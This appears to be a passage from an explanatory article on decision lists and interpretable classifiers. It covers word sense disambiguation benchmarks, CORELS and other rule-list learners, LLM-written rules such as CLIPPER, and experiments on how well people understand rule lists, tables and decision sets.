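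But the new tests were harder than the accent tests, because many words had ten or more senses, some of them close in meaning. *A Comparison between Supervised Learning Algorithms for Word Sense Disambiguation*, by Escudero, Màrquez and Rigau, compared five methods on 21 common English words with about ten senses each. Always choosing the most common sense was right 46.6% of the time. Decision lists and a simple Bayesian classifier both scored 61.6%, and boosting scored 66.3%. Boosting combines a large amount of evidence by training many weak rules one after another, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and adding up their votes.

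All five methods did badly on unfamiliar text. When Escudero and colleagues trained the decision lists on newspaper articles and tested them on a more varied collection, accuracy fell to 43.0%. Always choosing each word's most frequent sense in that collection would have given 45.5%. Boosting reached 47.1%, so combining more clues helped only slightly when the clues were no longer reliable.

In 2002 Yarowsky took part in a wider comparison. Florian and Yarowsky, in *Modeling Consensus*, ran six classifiers on 234 ambiguous words in four languages, then combined five of them:

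| Test | Commonest sense | Decision list | Best single classifier | Classifiers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, first Senseval | 63.2% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| English, second Senseval | 48.3% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| Spanish | 45.9% | 65.1% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Basque | 62.7% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% |
| Swedish | 46.2% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

The decision list was never the best single classifier, trailing the best one by half a point in Basque and 6.5 points in Swedish. The combination beat each individual method on all five tests.

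Florian and Yarowsky also removed one type of clue at a time. Without the unordered words from the wider context, the Bayesian classifier lost 14.7 points and the list only 2.0. Without the words and patterns right next to the target, the list lost 4.5 points, more than any other method they tested in this way. The list relied on a few strong clues next to the target, while the Bayesian classifier added up many weak clues about the topic.

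By 2001, Yarowsky's own group no longer relied on the decision list alone. *The Johns Hopkins SENSEVAL2 System Descriptions*, by Yarowsky, Cucerzan and colleagues, describes an entry from that year in which a decision list was one of several voting classifiers. Decision lists were also still useful for research. *Word sense disambiguation criteria*, a study of which clues are most useful, ran a decision list alongside a Bayesian classifier, partly because each of the list's decisions could be traced to one feature.

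The best large language models now identify word senses more accurately than older systems built for the task. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave 57 models a word in context and a numbered set of dictionary senses to choose from. GPT-5.5 did best, with 95.6% of 4,861 test items correct, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within a point of it. Four older systems, built specifically for the task and trained on labelled examples, scored between 79.7% and 85.2%. Always choosing the most common sense scored 61.6%. When the researchers merged senses that differ only slightly, the leading models reached 98.7%.

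The change came quickly. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meconi and others in which GPT-4o only matched the best specialised system, at about 83%, and scored well below a human expert.

Philippov and colleagues did not test a decision list, so the exact gap is unknown. *Exploring automatic word sense disambiguation with decision lists and the Web* reports the nearest older figure, 68% precision for decision lists on general text, with senses also taken from WordNet. Part of the difference comes from better test labels, since correcting mistakes in the answer key raised GPT-5.5's score by 10.2 points. But the same corrections raised the older trained systems' scores by only about 3 points, and one score fell slightly, so they don't explain why the language models are ahead.

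Yarowsky preferred readable lists on the assumption that other methods were about as accurate, which is no longer true for English word senses. Choosing a list now means giving up a lot of accuracy, but the alternative is a black box. Simple methods are still cheaper, though by less than it might seem. GPT-5.5 cost about $10,700 per million items at its highest setting, but Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 92.4% for about $35.

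### When one clue is enough

Yarowsky's 1993 measurements show fairly exactly when a single clue is enough to decide an ambiguous word's meaning. The clue should be next to the word, because a distant word seen only once is weak evidence. A noun, verb, adjective or adverb directly to the right gave the correct one of two meanings 97% of the time, if the program had seen it there before. For an ambiguous noun, the content word directly to the left was correct 99% of the time. For a verb, the object was a better clue (95%) than the subject (about 90%).

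Only 29% of cases had a usable content word directly to the right of the ambiguous word. Another 57% had no content word there, and the other 14% had one that had not appeared there in the training data. Yarowsky used weaker clues for these remaining cases, and accuracy over all cases was 92%. So a list can be nearly perfect on the cases that its top lines decide and much less reliable on those decided further down.

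The strength of the line that fires helps a reader judge when the discarded clues matter. A decision based on "la cote", with counts of 766 to 1, does not need them. One based on "notre cote", with counts of 70 to 10, would be wrong about one time in eight, so the discarded clues are worth using. A program could let the list decide when a strong line fires and pass the other cases to a method that weighs all the evidence, though the answers for those cases would be less readable.

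For some distinctions, a decision list has no strong rule to use. Philippov and colleagues corrected one error in the phrase "calling the faithful to evensong". One of their lexicographers chose the sense of "call" solely because its object is a group of people and not a meeting, and a rule could test that. But they also corrected an error in a sentence beginning "However", where the reviewers had to decide whether the word meant "despite that" or "by contrast". That depends on how the sentence relates to the one before it, and can't be determined from any neighbouring word.

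## How accurate are short rule lists compared with black boxes?

Yarowsky built long lists and lost accuracy when he shortened them. Later researchers first decided roughly how long a readable list can be, often about ten rules, and then looked for the most accurate list within that limit.

Most of these studies used tabular data, with one row per patient or defendant and columns for facts such as age. A reader can understand a condition like "age over 60" but not one about individual pixels in a photograph, and the comparison with black boxes turns out differently for images.

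### Learning short lists

Sequential covering, the method that produced the list of house prices, is greedy. It picks the rule that looks best at each step and never revises earlier choices. This is fast, but it can miss rules whose conditions are useless on their own. Suppose a lamp with two switches lights up when exactly one of them is on. Neither switch alone predicts whether the lamp is lit, so a program that adds one condition at a time has no basis for choosing either. In *Better Short than Greedy*, Boley, Teshuva and colleagues (2021) simulated problems of this kind and found that as the number of features grew, the accuracy of greedy methods soon fell to the level of guessing. Adding many more rules helped, but adding training data did not.

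Letham and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, presented Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that compares whole lists. It first collects many conditions that are common in the data, a step called rule mining, and then only has to choose some of them and put them in order. Each possible list starts with a prior probability, which is higher for lists with few rules and few conditions per rule, and the training data raise or lower it. The lists that end up most probable tend to be short and accurate.

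Letham and colleagues' main example is a decision list that predicts strokes. They report that it was as easy to interpret as CHADS₂, a short scoring system doctors already had for estimating stroke risk, and more accurate. On other data, their method was about as accurate as the best algorithms of the time. But it searches only some of the possible lists, so a user cannot tell whether a better one exists.

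A falling rule list is a decision list in which the probability of the outcome never rises from one line to the next. In a list for stroke risk, line 1 covers the patients at highest risk, so a doctor with time for only a few patients could work down from the top. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (Chen and Rudin, 2017) presents an algorithm for finding good lists of this kind. The restriction rules out lists that start with a low-risk exception, as Rivest's patterns with exceptions often would. It can never improve the fit to the training data, because every falling list is also an ordinary decision list.

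### CORELS and the price of a rule

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, went further and built a program that proves its list is the best one. The program, CORELS, gives every list a score and looks for the lowest:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The default rule does not count towards the number of rules. The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is penalized as much as misclassifying another 1% of the training cases, so a rule is worth adding only if it reduces training error by more than 1 percentage point.

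Suppose two lists predict which of 1,000 defendants will be arrested again. These numbers are invented:

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 3 | 10 |
| Errors in 1,000 training cases | 335 | 310 |
| Score if λ = 0.005 | 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350 | 0.310 + 0.050 = 0.360 |
| Score if λ = 0.001 | 0.335 + 0.003 = 0.338 | 0.310 + 0.010 = 0.320 |

List B's seven extra rules correct 25 errors, or about 3.6 each. When λ is 0.005, each rule has to correct at least five errors to offset its penalty, so list A scores better despite being less accurate. When λ is 0.001, list B scores better. By choosing λ, the user decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

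### Searching without checking every list

With 1,000 candidate conditions and up to ten rules, there are about 10³⁰ possible lists. CORELS uses a technique called branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. It builds lists from the top down, one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest score any completed version could have.

The program can do this because once a rule has fired on a case, no later rule can change the answer, so any errors that the first few rules make are permanent. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.350 with λ at 0.005, and the program is evaluating a three-rule beginning that already misclassifies 340 of the 1,000 defendants. Every list that begins this way will score at least 0.340 + 0.015 = 0.355, so the program can discard them all without evaluating each one.

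Several other facts reduce the work:

- Each rule in the best list must classify at least a share λ of the training cases correctly, because otherwise deleting it would improve the score. With 6,217 training cases and λ at 0.005, that means at least 32 people.
- The same rules in a different order leave the same residual data, so the program only needs to keep the most accurate order. For 1,000 conditions and ten rules, this cuts the number of lists by a factor of about 360,000.
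- If some people have identical features but different outcomes, every list must be wrong about some of them. The program adds these unavoidable errors to the minimum score.

When no unfinished list could still beat the best one found, that list is optimal. Angelino and colleagues timed the search on data about weapons searches by New York police, with 46 candidate conditions:

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including the proof |
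|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

The program usually finds the best list early and spends most of its time proving that no better list exists. Running time rises steeply as the penalty for each added rule shrinks and lists get longer, so the method suits the short lists that people can read.

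### What the certificate guarantees

CORELS produces a list and a certificate of optimality, which guarantees that no other list made from the same candidate conditions has a lower score on the training data for the chosen λ.

It does not guarantee accuracy on new cases. This matters less for short lists, because ten rules can memorize little of the training data. In the experiments on re-arrest, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

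The limit to pre-mined conditions matters more. For re-arrest, the program had 13 yes-or-no features, which it combined into about 122 conditions of at most two features each. Age came in five bands: 18–20, 21–22, 23–25, 26–45 and over 45. No list could use age to distinguish a 28-year-old from a 44-year-old, and if that distinction had mattered, the certificate would not have shown it. Angelino and colleagues had replaced the three age bands in the original data with finer ones for young people. Leaving out rare conditions, by contrast, doesn't affect the result, since a rule that covers less than a share λ of the cases can't be in the best list.

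The certificate also applies only to decision lists, so a tree or a weighted sum using the same features might do better. The score counts all errors equally, although jailing someone who would not have reoffended is a different mistake from releasing someone who then reoffends.

Within these limits, CORELS's certificate of optimality helps compare lists with black boxes. If a greedy method finds only poor lists, the user can't tell whether the method failed or no good short list exists. If CORELS proves that even the best list is poor, the user knows that the problem is the features or the form of the model, and has a reason to try something more complicated.

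### Larger data sets

Exact methods like CORELS become slow on very large data sets. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, draw a random sample of the cases and run an exact method on the sample. They give a formula for how large the sample must be for the best list on the sample to be nearly the best on all the data.

The sample size depends on the number of features, the maximum length of the list and its rules, and the precision the user wants, but not on the size of the full data set. For lists of up to five rules with up to two conditions each, chosen from 100 features, a sample of about 236,000 cases is enough by the formula to be 95% sure that the list's score is within 0.01 of the best possible, if the best score is 0.1 or lower. If the best score is higher, the margin is 10% of it.

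In one set of experiments, sampling was up to about 100 times as fast as exact methods on the full data. Sampling reduces the number of cases but not the number of possible lists, so it helps less when a user wants long lists or has thousands of features.

### Tests against COMPAS and other algorithms

Angelino and colleagues compared their CORELS rule lists with COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that US courts use and whose formula is secret. The task was to predict which of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be charged with a new crime within two years. Across ten test sets, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. This difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets, so the two were about equally accurate. The lists had only three or four rules, about age, sex and earlier offences, whereas COMPAS needs answers to more than 130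 questions.

They also ran eight other algorithms on the same records, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and support vector machines. A person can't easily follow either of these. None of the differences in accuracy among the algorithms was statistically significant.

This shows that a black box has no advantage on these data, but none of the methods predicted well. About 46% of the defendants were charged again, so always predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time, and every method improved on that by only about 12 percentage points. When the recorded facts are only weakly related to the outcome, a complicated model can find little that a simple one misses. A tie here is therefore weak evidence about problems that are easier to predict.

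Accuracy is a poor measure for the tests on weapons. Police found a weapon in only about 3% of the 325,800 searches in one data set, so a program that always predicted "no weapon" would be about 97% accurate without finding any. Angelino and colleagues instead compared methods by how many weapons each would have found and how many people the police would have had to search. Their lists, with about three to five rules, found at least 40% of the weapons while requiring searches of fewer than a quarter of the people. An existing three-item points system would have required searches of more than 30% of the people to match the best of the lists.

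On a smaller set of searches, logistic regression (a weighted sum), support vector machines and AdaBoost (a form of boosting) found the most weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS found a middling share of the weapons and raised relatively few false alarms. Angelino and colleagues call its performance comparable or better, but which method is best depends on how bad a missed weapon is compared with a needless search.

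### Is there a trade-off?

Rudin argues that on structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complicated classifiers, such as deep neural networks and random forests, and much simpler ones, such as decision lists. Many researchers have assumed that a more accurate model must be harder to understand, which Rudin calls a myth.

A widely shown graph from a US defence research programme on explainable AI depicts a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Rudin points out that the graph isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. Comparisons of algorithms can also be unfair, for example if they set a tree-learning algorithm from 1984 against a deep network from 2018.

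A benchmark gives every algorithm the same fixed data, but in real projects people look at the results, find mistakes in the data, and try again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from sources that included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The large improvements came from reading the models, noticing false assumptions and reprocessing the data, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones. If this is typical, benchmarks understate the accuracy of readable models. But this is one project, described by someone who worked on it, and no benchmark measures the effect.

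*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) agrees that complicated models are not inherently more accurate, but holds that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does appear in some situations. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a complicated model can be more accurate when the true relationship is complex, the data are spread widely over the possible values, and there are enough data to fit such a model. A short list can already express a simple relationship, and a complicated model trained on scarce data will fit chance patterns in them.

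Rudin's claim applies only after someone has turned the raw data into meaningful features, so part of a short list's accuracy may come from the person who defined its conditions. Rudin also concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that some fields might need a complete black box for high-stakes decisions, though none of Rudin's own projects did.

The two sides mostly disagree about how often the conditions for a trade-off hold. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real data sets, but this observation covers only the data sets people have tried. For a long time there was also little systematic evidence. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) points out that most large comparisons cover general-purpose algorithms and leave out the interpretable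 ones.

### Decision lists against weighted votes

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) compares 12 interpretable methods on eight tabular data sets. The tasks include predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a customer will leave a phone company and whether a defendant will reoffend. Kruschel and colleagues had picked these data sets as suitable for interpretable models in a 2026 study in *Business & Information Systems Engineering*, so the results may make such models look better than they would on other data.

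Over 4,510 runs with different amounts of training data, SLIPPER was the strongest rule learner and CORELS came second. But SLIPPER learns a small set of weighted rules rather than a decision list. It adds up the weights of all the rules that match a case and predicts according to whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose the default has a weight of −1.0, one rule has +0.7 and another has +0.5. A case that matches only the first rule gets −0.3, so the prediction is no. A case that matches both gets +0.2, so the prediction is yes. In a decision list, the first matching rule would determine the prediction in both cases.

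The weight of a SLIPPER rule is half the logarithm of the ratio between the "yes" and "no" cases it covers, with a small constant added to each. This is close to Yarowsky's evidence strength, but SLIPPER also reweights the training cases after each rule, so that those the rule got wrong count for more and those it got right count for less. If the program tried the same rule again immediately afterwards, the rule would get a weight of zero because the "yes" and "no" cases it covers would balance. This partly solves the problem of double counting, which Yarowsky avoided by using only one clue.

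These are the error rates with 1,200 training cases. The greedy decision list is a simple list built one rule at a time. The boosted stumps are 15 one-condition rules that all vote.

| Task | CORELS | Greedy decision list | SLIPPER | Boosted stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 17.8% | 22.5% | 15.6% | 15.8% |
| Bank customer accepts offer | 11.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Reoffending | 34.8% | 36.1% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
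| Loan repayment | 31.6% | 30.3% | 30.5% | 28.9% |
| Stroke | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Customer leaves | 22.5% | 26.5% | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| Safe drinking water | 38.3% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 37.9% |
| Average | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.0% | 21.7% |

On average, the CORELS lists made about one more error per 100 cases than SLIPPER. About three quarters of this difference comes from three tasks (income, reoffending and loans), each with a gap of roughly one to two percentage points. The tie on strokes is probably uninformative, because strokes are rare and the identical scores suggest that every method predicted that nobody would have one.

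The comparison may be slightly unfair to CORELS. Kumar and colleagues stopped its search after 10,000 steps, so it may not always have found the best list, and they grouped its numeric inputs, such as age or income, into only four bands. The comparison may also favor SLIPPER, which one of the team, William Cohen, invented with Yoram Singer in 1999. The version of SLIPPER that ranked first was the team's own reimplementation, and another version failed in 50 of 380 settings.

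None of these methods is a black box the way a deep network is, so the study measures how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a decision list over another fairly readable model. Boley and colleagues even hold that weighted rules are easier to interpret than a list, because each weighted rule has its own effect regardless of the others, while a rule in a list can be understood only together with the rules before it.

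### Rules written by a language model

Kumar and colleagues then replaced SLIPPER's search for rules with a large language model, and called the result CLIPPER. In each round, the program gives the model up to 100 training cases, favouring those that the existing rules get wrong, and has it write one rule in short Python code. The program checks the rule on all the training cases, gives it a weight, and keeps it if it is good enough. Most experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, and each classifier cost about four cents. The finished classifier is ordinary code that runs without the language model.

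The language model can draw on general knowledge about the world. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless codes, the average error with 250 training cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. A person given the coded table would presumably also find it harder to write good rules.

They also tried a different way of combining the rules. It removes the cases that each rule covers before looking for the next, and predicts "yes" as soon as any rule matches. The result is a decision list in which every rule gives the same answer and the default gives the other. These are the average error rates on the seven larger data sets:

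| Training cases | Search, weighted votes | Search, decision list | Language model, weighted votes | Language model, decision list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.2% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 24.6% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| 600 | 22.4% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| 1,200 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 22.4% | 22.5% |
| 2,000 | 21.3% | 22.6% | 22.2% | 22.4% |

When a conventional search finds the rules, the decision list is always less accurate than weighted votes, by half a point with 100 cases and 1.3 points with 2,000. When the language model writes the rules, the two differ by at most 0.4 points, and neither is consistently better. This may be because each of the language model's rules is good enough to stand alone, which leaves less for the votes to correct. The language model helps most when data are scarce. With 2,000 cases, the conventional search with weighted votes is the most accurate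 of the four combinations.

The rule sets are short, with a median size between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version of CLIPPER and the amount of training data. But Kumar and colleagues note that one Python rule can contain several operations, so the count understates the work of reading the rules.

On text, the gains were larger. The tasks were to spot spam in text messages and YouTube comments, and to tell whether sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews were positive or negative. With 750 training examples, and with both methods limited to testing whether particular words occur, CLIPPER had an average error of 16.4% and SLIPPER 26.0%. When CLIPPER could read the raw text and search for patterns in it, its error fell to 14.8%:

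| Task | CLIPPER, raw text | SLIPPER | Best older tree method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| YouTube spam | 8.3% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 24.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 19.6% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Average | 14.8% | 26.0% | 21.3% |

SLIPPER did unusually badly on YouTube spam, where the tree method beat both SLIPPER and CLIPPER. Without that task, CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER on raw text shrinks from 11 points to just under 8, which is still large.

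A more serious worry is that the language model may have seen these well-known data sets during training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a collection of economics abstracts, sorted by whether the paper used machine learning, whose labels appeared only after the model's training had ended. CLIPPER had an error of 6.9% when reading the raw text and 9.0% when limited to single words, compared with 8.4% for SLIPPER and 13.3% for CORELS. CLIPPER's large lead with single words therefore did not carry over to the one data set the model could not have seen, although that task is also easier because words such as "neural" are strong clues to the label.

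A similar method leaves the rules in English. In Narrative Learning, which Baker (2025) describes in *It's 2025*, one language model writes instructions and a smaller one applies them to each case. For survival on the Titanic, one set of instructions was a decision list with three rules and a default. Baker reports that the method beat seven explainable ones, including CORELS and Bayesian Rule Lists, on five of six small data sets. The accuracy figures look unreliable, because a program that always picks the more common of two classes gets only 39% on one data set, when it should be right at least half the time. A computer follows CLIPPER's Python rules exactly, but a language model that reads English rules is itself a black box and may not apply them as written. The final answer was also a majority vote among three sets of instructions.

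### Raw text and images

Kumar and colleagues did not test a neural classifier, so their results show how accurate rules can be on text but not how much less accurate they are than a neural classifier. The nearest evidence comes from identifying word senses, where language models are much more accurate than older decision lists.

How much accuracy a rule list loses on text depends on the task. Rules work well when the answer depends on a short pattern. In one experiment, CLIPPER wrote rules to extract facts such as a patient's age or sodium level from medical notes. A rule for age looks for a number followed by "-year-old". On a test with 1,120 facts to find, the rules found 91%, and 96% of the values they returned were correct.

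Short rule lists do worse when the answer depends on what a whole passage means. Even the best rules misclassified about one in five Amazon and Yelp sentences and one in four from IMDb, where guessing would get half wrong. A sentence like "I really wanted to love this film" implies disappointment but contains only positive words. A harder test was to predict from a patient's notes which of 55 medical calculators a doctor needed. CLIPPER was right at most 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%. Chance would give less than 2%, but neither program is close to usable. Some errors may have been unavoidable because the programs were given only the notes, not the doctor's question.

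Images are the hardest case for short rule lists. A colour photograph 200 pixels wide and 200 high is a table row of 120,000 numbers, and no single number means much by itself. A rule such as "if pixel 5,012 is bright, predict *cat*" could fail if the cat were slightly further left. A neural network can learn to recognize edges, then shapes, then ears, wherever they are in the picture.

A decision list could use a neural network's outputs as its features, as in "if there are whiskers and pointed ears, predict *cat*". Anyone could read that list and follow its decisions, but whether a picture counts as containing whiskers would still depend on the neural network, which is a black box.

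## Do people understand decision lists better than other models?

Yarowsky offered printed extracts as evidence that people could read his lists, which was not unusual. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) observe in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that researchers commonly call a model interpretable because its results make sense to the researchers themselves. Fewer researchers have run experiments, in which they ask people questions about a model and record how many answers are right, how long each one takes and sometimes how confident people feel.

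The results depend heavily on what participants are asked. Asking what the list predicts for a particular patient tests whether they can follow one decision, while asking which patients the list diagnoses with depression tests whether they understand the whole model. Most of the evidence on decision lists concerns the whole model, and most of it is unfavourable.

### Tables, trees and text

Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, had people solve problems with decision tables, decision trees, if-then rules that test one feature at a time, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and afterwards voted them the easiest to use.

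A decision table gives each combination of conditions its own row. For the invented houses it looks like this:

| Location | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| good | big | high |
| good | small or medium | ok |
| bad | any | low |

No house fits two rows, so the rows can stand in any order, like the rules of the house decision set.

Huysmans and colleagues also varied model size. With larger models, people gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the experiment.

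Earlier comparisons of formats have produced conflicting results. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes one by Subramanian and others, where trees worked better than tables for simulating investment decisions. In another, text written as if-then-else rules worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. That is the best result for anything close to a decision list, and it covers only one kind of question.

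### Why order burdens a reader

Lakkaraju and colleagues print a decision list learned from medical records. The last column below, added here, counts the conditions a reader has to check to be sure that a line fires.

| Line | Conditions | Diagnosis | Conditions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | respiratory illness, smoker, aged 50 or more | lung cancer | 3 |
| 2 | risk of depression | depression | 4 |
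| 3 | body mass index above a threshold, aged 60 or more | diabetes | 6 |
| 4 | headaches, dizziness | depression | 8 |
| 5 | visits to the doctor above a threshold | diabetes | 9 |
| 6 | tiredness | depression | 10 |
| 7 | none (default) | diabetes | 10 |

Following one patient through this list takes at most ten checks. Describing everyone the list diagnoses with depression is much harder, because lines 2, 4 and 6 all give that diagnosis and each has its own exclusions.

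Line 6 applies only to tired patients who match none of the five lines above it, although it looks like the simplest rule in the list apart from the default. A patient can fail to match line 1 by having no respiratory illness, by not smoking or by being under 50, and can fail to match lines 3 and 4 in two ways each. That makes twelve combinations, two of which are redundant because everyone under 50 is also under 60. Without "else", line 6 would therefore become ten separate rules.

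The burden comes from lines that give different answers. If every line gave the same answer and only the default gave another, a reader could take the lines in any order, as with the decision lists that Kumar, Cohen and Cohen built with a language model. The medical list is close to the worst case because the answer changes at every line.

Lakkaraju and colleagues measure the length of a rule in a decision list by counting its conditions and those of all the rules above it. On the medical data, the average rule had 8.5 conditions in a decision list and 3.2 in their decision set, although the two models had about the same number of rules (11 and 12). This measure assumes that readers have to work through the earlier rules. It would take an experiment to show whether that makes them slower or less accurate.

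### Decision sets against decision lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, all of whom already knew how if-then-else rules work. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the medical records. Bayesian Rule Lists, the method Letham and colleagues used to predict strokes, produced the decision list.

Ten of the twelve questions were true or false. In a typical one, the students read a few facts about a patient, such as a respiratory illness and smoking, and judged whether these were enough to be absolutely sure of a diagnosis. In the other two, they had to describe in plain language all the patients the model would diagnose with a particular disease.

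| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Time per question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Describe a class | Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Describe a class | Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Describe a class | Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The most common mistake students made with decision lists was to ignore the rules above the one they were describing. Most students described whichever model they had seen as a collection of separate conditions, which is right for a decision set but wrong for a list. They apparently read the lists as sets, even though they knew what "else" means.

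The gap in written descriptions is too large to be due to chance, but the times for that task are less reliable. If about half the students saw the list, they wrote fewer than 50 descriptions in total, so the 397-second figure is based on about eight correct ones.

The questions also suited decision sets, which Lakkaraju and colleagues had designed themselves. Every question concerned a whole class or a patient with some facts missing. Participants never had to find the model's prediction for a patient when given all the facts, a task that a decision list makes easy. That task would also have been a harder test of decision sets, which sometimes need a tie-break.

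The experiment therefore shows that people who can program an if-then-else statement usually misdescribe a list of about eleven rules, but it doesn't show that they would misapply one.

### What slows readers down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested three possible sources of difficulty other than order, using decision sets they wrote by hand. They recruited 900 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge.

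The participants did three tasks. They chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules, checked one that the researchers suggested, or decided whether the verdict on a suggestion would change if one fact about the alien changed. These are the effects on the time people took to give a correct answer, with a range because the food and medicine versions gave slightly different results:

| Change to the rules | Extra time |
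|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's answer | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the alien's features | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not statistically significant) |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. For example, a medical model might define "frail" as "over 80 or underweight" and use that term in several rules. Lage and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with new concepts than when the rules spelled out the combination each time, perhaps because they had to look in two places.

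None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions told people to put accuracy before speed. But people were less accurate when they answered questions about a changed fact than when they worked out an answer from the rules, and they took about 9 to 21 seconds longer. Someone who wants to know whether a model would treat a person differently if that person were of another race has to answer this kind of question.

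Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits in the analysis. The times therefore come from people who were already fairly good at following logical rules. The exclusions are also evidence about lay readers, since more than half of the recruits could not reliably use rules of this kind after a short tutorial.

Added length probably makes a decision list harder to understand than these results suggest. The sets had at most ten lines, and a reader of a set can skip to the lines that mention the facts at hand, whereas doing so in a list can lead to the wrong prediction.

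### The same rules in a different layout

The way rules are presented can also affect how quickly people read them. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, divided 338 people in the United States and Britain into four groups and showed them all the same 18 rules over eight features. One group saw ordinary lines of text. The other three saw a grid with a column for each feature, with the conditions shown as text, small coloured graphics, or both, depending on the group.

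Some questions asked for the most common prediction among the rules that matched a partial description of a person. People took a little over 40 seconds to answer these with ordinary text and about 19 seconds less with aligned columns. Other questions went from prediction to features, for example asking which value of a feature was most common among the rules that predict high risk. People answered these 7 to 11 seconds faster with the columns. Accuracy differed by at most three percentage points, and confidence hardly changed.

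This may partly explain why decision tables did so well in the earlier experiment. A decision list can have aligned columns too, as long as its rows stay in order. The columns would make it quicker to find the lines that mention a feature, but the reader would still have to take into account the lines above each one.

In a pilot study, Yuan and colleagues used rules about diabetes with the real feature names, such as age. People gave the right answers by intuition and barely looked at the rules, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals for the main experiment. Similarly, a doctor who finds a medical decision list easy to read may be recognizing what they already believe, and could miss a rule that differs from it.

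### Short rules and convincing rules

Researchers usually treat smaller models as more comprehensible. Alex Freitas reviewed this practice in a 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible classification models*, and argued that size should not be the only measure of comprehensibility. For example, a decision list containing only the default rule "everyone is healthy" is as short as possible and anyone can apply it, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a diagnosis.

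Experts sometimes reject short explanations. In work Kononenko published in 1993, doctors found the rules from a decision tree too short. They preferred explanations from a simple Bayesian classifier, which showed the weight of every feature for and against the diagnosis. This is a problem for Yarowsky's lists, in which the whole explanation is one line. A single decisive clue is easy to understand, but it may not convince a specialist who knows that other facts matter.

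Familiarity with the subject seems to affect how people judge models of different sizes. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) had 100 students compare such models. The students found the larger models more comprehensible on data about labour agreements, which they knew something about, but preferred the smaller ones on data about contact lenses, which they knew little about.

In another experiment, crowd workers saw 158 pairs of machine-learned rules, one short and one long, and chose the more plausible rule in each pair. They preferred the longer rules about which mushrooms are poisonous and which cities have a high quality of life, but had no clear preference for rules about traffic deaths or film ratings. Some may have misread "and", which in ordinary speech can widen a group instead of narrowing it, as in "she invited friends and colleagues". When the researchers added test questions to ensure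 people read "and" in its logical sense, the preference for longer rules remained for mushrooms but was no longer significant for cities.

These studies measure what people find convincing or say they understand, not what they can do with a model. Huysmans and colleagues measured how well people performed and found that they did worse with larger models. Both findings can be true, since an extra condition can make a rule more believable but slower to apply.

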